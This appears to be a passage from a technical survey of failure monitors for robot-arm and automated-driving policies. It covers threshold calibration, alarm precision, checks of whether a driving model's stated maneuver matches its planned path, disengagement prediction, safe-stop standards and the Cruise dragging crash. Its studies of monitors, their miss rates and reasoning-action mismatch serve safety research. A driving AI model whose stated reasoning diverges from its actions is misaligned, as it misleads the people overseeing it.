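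*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that this kind of guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the underlying model. A poor probe just makes the program more likely to decline.

### How well the limits hold on new tasks

Podolinsky and colleagues compared three ways of calibrating the same probe in 14 runs on LIBERO-X. For each false-alarm target, they report the highest early detection target that Learn-then-Test could certify in at least half of the runs. The last three columns show the share of runs in which the false-alarm target held on new tasks. For Learn-then-Test, this counts only the certified runs.

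| False-alarm target | Early detection target | Runs certified | Learn-then-Test | Constant conformal threshold | Moving conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 0 of 14 | – | 50% | 36% |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 14% | 29% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 21% | 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 7% | 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
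| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

At targets from 15% to 50%, Learn-then-Test declined to give a threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. When it gave one, it met the false-alarm target in 40–86% of runs and the early detection target in 57–90%. At the same targets, the constant threshold met the false-alarm target in at most 21% of runs and the moving threshold in up to 29%, although Podolinsky and colleagues give "at most 21%" for the alternatives. On familiar tasks, Learn-then-Test met both targets in every run where it gave a threshold.

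The comparison makes the conformal thresholds look worse than they are. They are designed to keep the false-alarm rate within the target only on average, so individual runs can exceed it. On familiar tasks, the constant threshold met its target in 57–71% of runs, but its average false-alarm rate was at most 0.1 percentage points above the target. On new tasks, its average was too high, at 37% for a target of 20%.

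Learn-then-Test does better largely because it picks more cautious thresholds. On new tasks, with its thresholds for a 30% target, the probe raised false alarms in 24.5% of successes and caught 50.6% of failures early. The constant conformal threshold gave nearly the same results, 25.8% and 50.7%, with a 15% target. Learn-then-Test's target was therefore closer to the false alarm rate an operator would actually get, but the probe was no better at recognizing failures. Learn-then-Test can also show the developer that the probe isn't good enough, which the conformal methods can't do.

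The certified targets are modest, since flagging 15% of rollouts at random on their first step would meet the 15% pair. There is also no formal guarantee on new tasks, where Podolinsky and colleagues describe their percentages as trends because several runs shared the same tasks.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a robot makes 500 deliveries in a shift and 5% of them fail. Its monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. On average, the 25 failures produce 20 alarms and the 475 successes produce 47.5, so only about 30% of the alarms are correct. If 1% of deliveries fail, the same monitor produces 4 true alarms and 49.5 false ones, so about 7% are correct.

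In general, if π is the share of rollouts that fail, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

P(failure | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

An alarm from this monitor multiplies the odds of failure by d/f, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 8. That is useful evidence, but if 5% of deliveries fail, it raises the odds only from 1:19 to 8:19, so most alarms are still false. For half of the alarms to be right at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 4.2% if 5% of deliveries fail, and to 0.8% if 1% do. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 0.8% with a conformal threshold takes more than 120 successful calibration rollouts.

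Over an eight-hour shift, 47.5 false alarms is about one every ten minutes, and each takes some of a person's time. If there is no alarm, the chance of failure falls from 5% to 1.2%.

This problem can be hard to see in benchmarks because so many of their rollouts fail. Podolinsky and colleagues use their two targets to calculate a minimum for the share of alarms that are right, and get 58–71%. But about 58% of their calibration rollouts failed, so the 58% minimum, which comes from setting both targets at 15%, doesn't guarantee that an alarm adds any information. Targets of 20% and 35% give the 71% minimum, but if only 5% of rollouts failed, the same targets would give a minimum of just 8%. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest updating the estimated failure rate during operation, since the rate can differ a lot between the calibration tasks and new ones.

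### Choosing the least harmful response

A monitor that names modes can make several kinds of mistake. A *confusion matrix* counts how often it reports each mode when each mode is the true one. Here is an invented example for 1,000 deliveries, in which the arm goes left 2.4% of the time:

| | Monitor reports left | Monitor reports right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm goes left | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Arm goes right | 49 | 927 | 976 |
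| Total | 69 | 931 | 1,000 |

The monitor is correct 94.7% of the time, which is worse than the 97.6% it would get by always reporting "right". It is still useful because one kind of mistake is much more serious than the other. The arm is going left in 20 of the 69 cases (29%) where the monitor reports "left", and in 4 of the 931 cases (0.43%) where it reports "right".

Now suppose a person's hands are on the left, and count the harm of one unnecessary stop as 1. The other costs below are also invented:

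| Response | Harm if the arm is going left | Harm if the arm is going right |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 50 | 0 |
| Slow down | 20 | 0.2 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 |

The arm should choose the response with the lowest expected harm, which is the sum over the modes of each mode's probability times the harm in that mode. When the monitor reports left, the expected harm is 14.5 for continuing, 5.9 for slowing down and 1 for stopping, so the arm should stop even though it is probably going right. When the monitor reports right, the figures are 0.21, 0.29 and 1, so the arm should continue. Without a monitor, the best response is to slow down every time, for a total harm of 675 over the 1,000 deliveries. With the monitor, the total is 269, of which 200 comes from the four left turns it misses.

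The best action depends heavily on how bad each outcome is judged to be. If harm to the person counts ten times as much, making the first two entries 500 and 200, stopping is best even when the monitor reports "right". The monitor then no longer affects the decision, and the developer should move the jug or ask the person to move their hands.

Podolinsky and colleagues suggest a simpler rule for VLA-TuG, which is to respond to the riskiest of the three failure modes it ranks as most likely. This rule doesn't rely on the exact probabilities, which makes sense when they are inaccurate. But it can trigger a drastic response to a very unlikely mode. It can also miss the true mode, which often wasn't among the top three on new tasks.

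### Waiting for more evidence

A monitor can reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only after several scores in a row cross the threshold. Suppose a delivery takes 20 seconds, with a new score every 0.4 seconds, and each score has an independent 5% chance of crossing the threshold by accident. The chance of at least one crossing during the delivery is 92%, of two in a row about 11%, and of three in a row about 0.6%. But waiting delays the alarm. At 20 centimeters per second, the robot's hand travels 8 centimeters between the first crossing and the second, and 16 between the first and the third.

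Real scores are not independent from step to step, so requiring several threshold crossings in a row prevents fewer false alarms than independence would predict. Mahato and Ren's monitor required two crossings in a row and still averaged 3.32 warnings per undisturbed rollout. Their figures imply about 380 steps per rollout, and independent crossings would have produced about one warning over that many steps.

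*OGAM* ignores the first 2 seconds and stops the robot only after the alarm condition has lasted for 3 seconds. It also accounts for this delay when calibrating the threshold. For each successful rollout, it finds the lowest threshold that would have avoided a stop, then ranks those values instead of the highest scores. Brief spikes then don't raise the threshold, so the scores in some failed rollouts may cross it earlier, which offsets part of the delay. Three seconds is still far too long for the cup, which would travel 60 centimeters in that time.

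The expected-harm rule can also stop the arm too early. With the values in the table, stopping becomes the best response once the probability of left passes 4%. If the monitor starts at 2.4% and each observation favors left by 1.5 to 1, the probability passes 4% in two steps, or 0.8 seconds, compared with 17 steps to reach 95%. But random variation could also push it past 4% in as many as 58% of right-hand deliveries. Applied at every step, the rule doesn't account for the option of waiting for another observation. A better plan is to slow the arm first, then delay the decision about stopping until the last point where the arm can still halt before it reaches the hands.

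### When to calibrate again

Retraining the policy changes its activations and behavior, and moving the robot to another site changes what its cameras show. In both cases, new rollouts are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, so the guarantee no longer holds. Thresholds don't always transfer to new tasks or scenes. *SAFE* exceeded its false-alarm target in three of five tests on new tasks, and Xu and colleagues' thresholds from familiar scenes flagged most rollouts in some altered scenes. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) accepts that exchangeability holds only approximately on new tasks, but argues that its scores on successful rollouts look similar enough for its thresholds to transfer.

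*SAFECAST* (2026) prepares for such changes by altering the camera images or instructions, running the policy again, and adding the results to the calibration data. The altered runs also supply failures, which Learn-then-Test needs. In one simulated test, the ordinary calibration set had 45 successes and 5 failures, and the altered one had 53 successes and 37 failures. But the developer has to guess what kinds of changes the robot will meet, and the average false-alarm rate over ordinary and altered scenes can be low even when the rate in one of them is high.

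Updating a monitor takes little computation. VLA-TuG trains in 6.8 seconds and calibrates in about a millisecond. Collecting the rollouts is harder, especially for a good policy. If 5% of deliveries fail, it takes about 2,000 deliveries to collect 100 failures. The robot also has to keep going after an alarm during these runs, because a delivery that stops early doesn't show whether it would have failed. The developer should therefore fill the cup with cold water and keep people away from the table.

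## Identifying maneuvers and impending failures in automated driving

An automated car that approaches a stopped truck can wait behind it or drive around it. These are strategy modes, like the two routes around the jug. Many driving planners list such alternatives explicitly before choosing one, so a monitor can often look up the intended maneuver instead of inferring it. It is harder to tell whether the car is carrying out that maneuver and whether it is about to fail.

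### How planners represent alternatives

A common design generates several candidate paths and scores them. DiffusionDrive produces 20 candidates per scene and MeanFuser produces eight. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) trains separate scorers to choose among these candidates. *DiffusionDriveV2* (2025) scores its candidates twice, first coarsely to make a shortlist and then more finely to choose the final path.

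One measure of a path's quality is the PDM Score, which *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) gives as

PDMS = NC · DAC · (5 · TTC + 5 · EP + 2 · C) / 12

NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, EP for progress and C for comfort. A path that waits behind the truck might get 0.2 for progress and full marks for everything else, for a total of 0.67. A clean pass scores 1, and one that causes a collision scores 0. The true score depends on what the other traffic does next, so the planner has to estimate it. *DA-WAM* (2026) points out that existing scorers mostly judge the current scene and rarely predict what would happen after each candidate path.

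A monitor could group the candidates by maneuver, as it would group the arm's sampled paths, and check whether the two highest-scoring candidates belong to different groups. But the scores measure quality, not the probability of each mode. The number of candidates in a group doesn't give that probability either, so if 15 of the 20 candidates wait behind the truck, the car doesn't necessarily have a 75% chance of waiting.

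Other diffusion planners start denoising partway through, from a fixed set of typical paths called anchors instead of pure noise, and adapt these paths to the scene. According to *AnchDrive* (2025), this takes fewer steps, but a fixed set is not flexible enough for some situations. A path's anchor could serve as a provisional label for its mode, but denoising can move the path away from its anchor, so classifying the finished path would be more reliable.

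Driving VLAs may also describe the maneuver in words before they generate a path. In each of these designs, the chosen maneuver is easy to log because the planner must output a winning candidate, an anchor or a sentence. An unintended mode does not appear in this log. Suppose a car drifts toward the next lane because its planner slightly misjudges where the lane is. Each new plan starts from the car's current position, so every plan can be labeled "keep lane", and the car can follow each one closely while it crosses the line.

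*XCoT-VLA* (2026) notes that the same motion can have different causes, so motion alone may not identify the maneuver. A half-meter move to the left could be a drift, a nudge around a cyclist or the start of a lane change. To tell them apart, a monitor needs a record of the intended maneuver and an independent reference, such as a lane map.

### Comparing the stated maneuver with the path

Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter driving VLA that Nvidia released in March 2026, provides both a stated maneuver and a path. Nvidia has since released a successor, but most of the measurements so far concern this model and its predecessor, Alpamayo-R1. At each planning step, Alpamayo 1.5 does the following:

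1. Its vision-language backbone takes in the camera images and the car's recent motion, and writes a short text that names a maneuver and a reason for it.
2. A diffusion action head, which has access to both the visual features and the activations of the text, turns noise into a path.
3. The path covers the next 6.4 seconds in 64 steps, and the model replaces it with a new one about every tenth of a second.

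In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 pairs of text and path from this model in scenes that a simulator reconstructed from real drives. They judged 50 of the texts unreliable, mostly because the text mentioned something the cameras didn't show, such as a lead vehicle that was in the next lane. In 26 of the other 100 pairs, the path didn't carry out the stated maneuver. That left 74 of the 150 pairs (49%) with a reliable text and a path that matched it. They chose the scenes for variety, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving.

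The texts were least reliable when the mode was about to change. For lane keeping, 61 of 75 were reliable, compared with 16 of 42 for lane changes and 3 of 10 for accelerating to overtake.

Yu and colleagues also built monitors to find the mismatches automatically. The simplest converts the text and the path into actions from a fixed list and compares them. The others ask a language model to score the match from 1 to 5, using either the path's coordinates alone or the coordinates plus the car's position relative to its lane. The lane information matters when the road curves. In one case, the text was "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", but the path ended 6.58 meters to the right of the car's original heading because the road was bending right. Relative to the center of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 meters right to 0.54 meters left, as the text described.

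| Monitor | Mismatches detected, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of actions | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Coordinates only, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | – |
| With lane position, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | – |
| With lane position, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| With lane position, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

Opus 5.5 ran in batches, so Yu and colleagues couldn't time it. At 50 kilometers per hour, a car travels 52 meters while DeepSeek checks one plan. The model Jev is fast enough to check nearly every plan because it outputs a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. However, it raised false alarms on 30% of the matching pairs. All these monitors also benefited from people removing the unreliable texts beforehand.

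A mismatch is a useful but incomplete warning of danger. Of the 26 mismatched paths, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones. The best monitor in the table flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. If a car confidently describes a dangerous overtaking maneuver and then performs it, the check will not flag it.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found far more mismatches. They checked which side the planned path ended on in every scene where the text announced a move left or right.

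| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | 46% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| AutoVLA, first set of scenes | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, second set of scenes | 66 of 74 | 89% |

For the Alpamayo models, the stated side predicted the side on which the path ended no better than chance. This test probably overstates the problem because it doesn't correct for the road's curvature. It would have counted the trash-bin case as a mismatch. A car that nudges around an obstacle may also be back in the middle of its lane 6.4 seconds later. But curves should bend left about as often as right, and Alpamayo 1.5's "left" and "right" paths ended only 0.01 meters apart at the median, so measurement error may not fully explain the result.

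Agreement between a model's text and its driving doesn't show that the text controls the car. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could shape both its text and its path. Manalu and colleagues found that deleting its text moved the path more than reversing the text's meaning did. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case in a model called ORION, whose text agreed with its acceleration or braking in 74–100% of measurements, depending on the situation. Yet replacing the text with repetitions of the word "depicts" shortened the predicted path by 0.85 meters on average, almost twice as much as substituting a genuine text from a braking scene.

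Alpamayo 1.5 had lower agreement in several situations, but its text had more influence. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car ahead while the model drove along an empty road, it traveled 20.1 meters less than usual in 5.9 seconds. They consider this effect an upper bound because the simulator's images were unlike the model's training data, which may have made it rely more on text. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that the paths of two driving VLAs hardly changed when inserted text called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration.

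Training strongly affects how well a model's stated reasoning matches its actions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), overall consistency between the two was 27.7% after ordinary imitation training, 43.4% after further training for accurate paths, and 57.5% when a vision-language model also judged the outputs during training. Anyone using the reasoning text as a mode label should therefore recheck that it matches the model's actions after each round of training.

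### Predicting disengagements on the road

Failure prediction in driving is older than these models. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a network to predict from camera images where a driving model would disagree with a human driver. The most substantial early work used real *disengagements*, the moments when an automated system hands back control or a safety driver takes over.

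In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, Kuhn (2022) trained classifiers to distinguish the ten seconds before a disengagement from ten-second stretches of successful driving. The data came from six months of BMW test drives around Munich and included 2,549 disengagements and an equal number of successful stretches. Separate classifiers used the car's physical state (speed, acceleration and steering), its planned paths and its camera images. Kuhn also averaged their three predictions.

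| Input | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Physical state | 78.8% | 0.852 |
| Planned paths | 79.6% | 0.872 |
| Camera images | 85.1% | 0.915 |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 |

The combined version still detected over 86% of disengagements seven seconds in advance, with a false-alarm rate below 15%. Planned paths were more informative than the physical state early on, but less informative in the last few seconds, once the trouble began to affect the car's motion.

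Half of the test stretches ended in a disengagement, a much higher share than in ordinary driving. If a car had one disengagement per hour, or one in every 360 ten-second stretches, the monitor would raise about 54 false alarms an hour at the same detection and false-alarm rates, and fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

Like some of the robot-arm probes, the classifier may mainly recognize difficult situations. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier image model as detecting "generally challenging situations such as crowded intersections". A disengagement also isn't always a planner failure, since a cautious safety driver may take over when the car would have driven on safely.

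BMW's recordings were private, and *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, another paper from the project, notes that no public disengagement data existed at the time. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) has since presented 16,446 clips of people taking over from driver-assistance systems, from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. It also describes a possible warning sign, based on a model of human driving that simulates the next second behind the lead vehicle from the same starting state. If the lead vehicle looms larger in reality than in the simulation, the assistance system is closing in faster than a person would, and a takeover is more likely. *DRARL* (2025) works backward from a disengagement to find the object responsible and the moment its behavior became a problem, such as when a pedestrian sped up. Such labels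 could help separate planner failures from unnecessary takeovers.

### Probes and anomaly scores for newer planners

Newer work monitors end-to-end planners, in which one network handles everything from camera images to the planned path. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on three such planners in the CARLA driving simulator. The planners keep separate activation vectors for other road users, the car itself and the map. The probe scores each vector and combines the scores so that a few very high ones dominate, which keeps one dangerous pedestrian from being averaged out. It learns to predict whether the car will collide with something, run a red light or stop sign, or leave its route within the next two seconds.

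The table compares it with a simpler monitor that measures how much the planner's recent paths and controls have changed. Both monitors use thresholds that flag at most 5% of the frames with no failure in the next two seconds. The average warning counts a missed failure as zero.

| Planner | AUROC, probe | AUROC, plan changes | Failures flagged, probe | Failures flagged, plan changes | Average warning, probe | Average warning, plan changes |
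|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 0.715 | 50% | 51% | 0.70 s | 0.63 s |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 0.751 | 73% | 57% | 1.12 s | 0.77 s |
| VAD | 0.853 | 0.810 | 71% | 72% | 1.23 s | 1.16 s |

The probe is clearly better at ranking frames, but it flags substantially more failures only with UniAD. The shares of failures flagged also overstate how well the monitors work. At 20 frames per second, a 5% limit allows an average of one falsely flagged frame per second. A monitor that flagged 5% of frames independently at random would have an 87% chance of flagging at least one of the 40 frames before a failure. Real scores rise and fall more slowly, which lowers that chance, but one of Liang and colleagues' other comparison monitors still flagged 49% of UniAD's failures with an AUROC of only 0.52. That 49% is a better baseline than zero for judging the probe's 73%.

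With thresholds fixed in advance, the probe flagged 69–72% of failures on new routes of the same kind and 50–68% on a second set, while raising false alarms on 3–6% of safe frames. Liang and colleagues also trained separate outputs for three broad failure modes, covering moving obstacles, fixed obstacles and rule violations. They tested each output only on its own type of event and did not test whether the highest output matched the type of failure.

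Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, asked whether a monitor needs activations. They ran the planner VAD on nuScenes, a set of recordings from real roads, and predicted when its planned path would average more than 2 meters from the human driver's path. A probe on the planner's activations reached an AUROC of 0.868. A small network that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the activations gave 0.917. The activations also didn't help predict contact with the road boundary, even though the simpler monitor had no map.

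Some of the high scores came from distinguishing turns from straight roads. Errors in the car's final heading are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so the driving command alone gave an AUROC of 0.795 for these errors. Within sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance. The BMW results may have a similar weakness, since left turns were more common before disengagements.

Anomaly scores did even worse. Advani and colleagues scored how unusual VAD's camera features and internal bird's-eye view were compared with the training data. These scores predicted large path errors or collisions with AUROCs of 0.500 and 0.526, which is about chance. Yu and colleagues tested SelfOracle, which trains a network to compress and rebuild familiar camera images and raises an alarm when the rebuilt image is poor. Its better version caught 3 of the 9 unsafe Alpamayo paths and raised 16 false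 alarms on 91 safe ones. In a separate set of hazardous scenes, it caught 1 of 15.

Simulators can distort these scores. Yu and colleagues explain that when the car leaves the route of the original recording, the reconstructed scene develops visual flaws that raise SelfOracle's score. A car on a real road can leave its lane without such flaws in the image, so SelfOracle might do worse there. Results for an older uncertainty score were also weaker on real recordings. According to Kuhn, it predicted 73% of crashes three seconds ahead in a simulator, but on BMW's road recordings, Kuhn's image classifier outperformed the best earlier image methods, including this score, by 32%.

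Recordings have real images, but the planner doesn't control the car, so its errors never build up and we can't tell whether its path would have caused a crash. Distance from the human path is a poor substitute for that outcome. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), a planner drove through simulated versions of nuScenes scenes, and its plans were closer to the human path in runs that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 meters) than in completed runs (2.0 meters). VAD's similar probe scores in CARLA (0.853) and on nuScenes (0.868) aren't evidence that a probe transfers from simulation to the road, because the CARLA probe predicts crashes and violations, while the nuScenes probe predicts disagreement with a human driver.

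### How driving differs as evidence

Driving has advantages over manipulation for studying mode detection. Researchers have thousands of recorded takeovers, while many of the robot-arm studies had a few dozen failures. Maneuvers such as lane changes also have agreed names and can be checked against a lane map, independently of the planner, whereas no comparable map exists for the many ways an arm can pick up a cup.

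The main disadvantage is the car's speed. When Liang and colleagues' probe flagged a failure, the warning came about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds ahead, on a test that counted at most two seconds of warning. In 1.4 seconds, the arm with the tea moves 28 centimeters, and a car at 100 kilometers per hour travels 39 meters. Even if it brakes hard, at 8 meters per second squared, with no delay, that car needs 48 meters to stop. At 50 kilometers per hour, it travels 19 meters in 1.4 seconds and needs only 12 to stop. Stopping in a traffic lane can also create a new hazard, whereas an arm can usually hold still safely.

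Failures are also much rarer per minute of operation, so false alarms matter more. Waiting for several alarms in a row adds little delay when a planner produces ten plans per second. With a small open model as the judge, Yu and colleagues found that requiring two consecutive mismatches raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but reduced the share of mismatches detected from 88% to 60%. They scored recorded plans and didn't use the alarms to control the car, so it isn't known whether the remaining alarms would have prevented any accidents.

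## Choosing a safe stop for the detected mode

An alarm prevents harm only if the machine's response is safer than carrying on. Most researchers test monitors only up to the alarm and assume that the machine can then stop safely. The arm with the tea usually can, provided it stops before it reaches the person's hands and keeps hold of the cup. But stopping may not be safe for an arm that is already pressing on someone's fingers, a two-legged robot in mid-step or a car in a tunnel.

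### Three ways to stop an arm

The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop:

| Category | What happens | Held cup | Trapped hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once and brakes clamp the joints | Jerks, and may fall if the gripper needs power | Stays pinned by the locked joints |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm, then lose power | Slows smoothly, but may still fall at the end | Stays pinned once the power is off |
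| 2 | The motors slow the arm and then hold it in position | Stays in the gripper | May stay under pressure, but the arm can back away on command |

The stop category matters for the tea because braking too hard would spill it. Suppose the tea comes to within 5 millimeters of the rim of a cup 8 centimeters across. While the arm brakes at a deceleration a, the surface tilts to a slope of a/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so the tea rises at the rim by 4 centimeters times a/g. Sloshing can roughly double this rise if the braking starts abruptly, so to keep the tea in the cup, the arm can brake at no more than about 0.6 meters per second squared. Stopping from 20 centimeters per second then takes a third of a second and 3.3 centimeters. A category 0 stop at 5 meters per second squared would take only 4 millimeters, but it would probably throw hot tea toward the hands it was meant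 to protect.

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots (last revised in 2025), requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1. A protective stop, which a device such as a light curtain triggers automatically, may leave the motors powered if a safety-rated function checks that the arm stays still. A mode monitor could therefore request a gentle category 2 stop, with the emergency stop as a separate last resort.

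None of the three stops is clearly safe for a trapped hand. A controller that holds a position behaves like a stiff spring. If its target is 5 millimeters inside the space the hand occupies and its stiffness is 20,000 newtons per meter, it presses with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram load. Cutting the power stops the motors from pushing, but the brakes then hold the arm in place and maintain whatever pressure remains on the hand. Backing the arm off a short distance is better, but it requires power and knowledge of where the hand is.

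### Robots that fall without power

Brakes can't keep a balancing robot upright. With its joints locked by brakes, a robot whose center of mass is at height h = 0.9 meters tips over like an upside-down pendulum, with a time constant of √(h/g), here 0.3 seconds. A lean of 1 degree grows to 30 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. If the joints go limp instead, the knees fold and the robot falls sooner.

A walking robot can't just freeze either. To come to rest from a speed v, it has to put a foot about v · √(h/g) ahead of its center of mass, where h is the height of the center of mass and g is gravitational acceleration. At 0.8 meters per second, that is 24 centimeters. Its safe stop is therefore a short movement, such as finishing the step and then kneeling, and the power has to stay on until the robot is down. Cutting the power at once could still do less harm if the motors are crushing someone.

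The published ISO standards leave a gap for balancing robots in industrial workplaces. *ISO NP 25785-1*, the British trade association MTA's notice of a proposed standard, explains that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 doesn't address industrial workplaces. The proposal has since become a committee draft and was still under review in mid-2026. According to ISO, it covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power".

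The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine humanoids carrying pots of coffee around a care home in 2036, which the draft would not cover. They cite a projection of about 82,000 humanoids shipped in 2026, up from about 2,500 in 2024, so this gap is becoming more important.

### The minimal risk condition

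An automated car that can't continue its trip should reach a *minimal risk condition*. BSI, the British standards body, defines this in its vocabulary as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. The car might have to end its trip because it breaks down, its driving system fails or it leaves the conditions the system was designed for.

A stop can meet the definition of a "minimal risk condition" even if its risk is not minimal in any objective sense, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposes ranking stopping places, from an active traffic lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a parking lot or the front of an emergency department.

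UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping. If the driver doesn't take over when asked, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally at no more than 4 meters per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 100 kilometers per hour takes about 96 meters and 7 seconds.

In June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. Governments approved identical requirements under two treaties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's vehicle approvals. The United States, China and Canada voted under the 1998 agreement, which lets each country decide how to use the rules in its own law.

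The version under the 1958 treaty isn't in force yet. Under a notice dated July 30 (United Nations, 2026), governments have six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, so it will probably take effect in late January 2027.

The new rules use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which is proposed guidance on the rules, explains that they set out when a car must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under the guidance, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and it might be in its lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a clarification proposed by the engineering society, adds that a car leaving its designed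 operating conditions must aim for a safe location.

A stop can therefore meet the definition and still be dangerous. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on incident reporting, notes that the rules don't require a report when a car reaches the condition in an unsafe place, or when conflicts occur on the way. Regulators might hear little about bad stops unless the stops led to another reportable event. Consumer Reports (2026) asked the US road safety agency to require crash reports that show whether the car had started such a fallback.

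### The Cruise collision

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise and a Nissan with a human driver waited in adjacent lanes at a red light in San Francisco. The light turned green, and a pedestrian started across the far side of the intersection against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan.

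Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. Koopman combined their reports into a timeline, in which zero is the moment the Cruise car hit her:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 s | The Cruise car's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision, but its software doesn't consider one |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
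| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 meters ahead |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | It hits her at 30 km/h, and its software labels the collision a side impact |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the car's motion |
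| 5.8 s | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 meters at up to 12 km/h |

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between pulling over and staying put after a collision based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It labeled this collision "lateral" and therefore commanded a pullover. Cruise says that with the corrected software, the car would have stayed where it was.

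The label was wrong partly because the car had lost track of the pedestrian. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that most of her body was out of the lidar's view. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified them as part of a person. Koopman adds that a mapping error also helped start the pullover, so the wrong label wasn't its only cause.

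Cruise's account also makes the car's driving before the impact sound better than it was. The recall report states that the car "braked aggressively" but still hit her. Koopman's timeline shows that the car slowed by less than 1 kilometer per hour before the impact and braked hard only afterwards. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had started braking when she entered its lane.

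By the expected-harm rule, the car should have stayed where it was, because blocking a lane does little expected harm compared with moving when there is even a modest chance that someone is under the car. Koopman concludes that a car shouldn't move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. A brief wait would also have given remote staff time to look. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. Cruise did have a reason to make its cars pull over. Stranded cars had repeatedly blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have influenced the design.

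Cruise estimated that this fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so a confusion matrix from ordinary test drives would probably contain no examples of it. To find it, the developers would have had to simulate a person under the car and check what the car did under each possible label.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, stating in part that the company hadn't disclosed the dragging when it met officials the morning after the crash. Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later and recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

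### Backup controllers

One way to limit the damage a learned policy can do is to pair it with a simpler controller that engineers can verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early version, the *Simplex architecture*, in the 1990s. Adapted to action chunks, it works like this:

1. The policy proposes its next actions.
2. A checker predicts every state the machine could be in by the next check, allowing for delays and errors in its model.
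3. If the backup controller could still bring the machine safely to rest from all of those states, the machine carries out the proposed actions.
4. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

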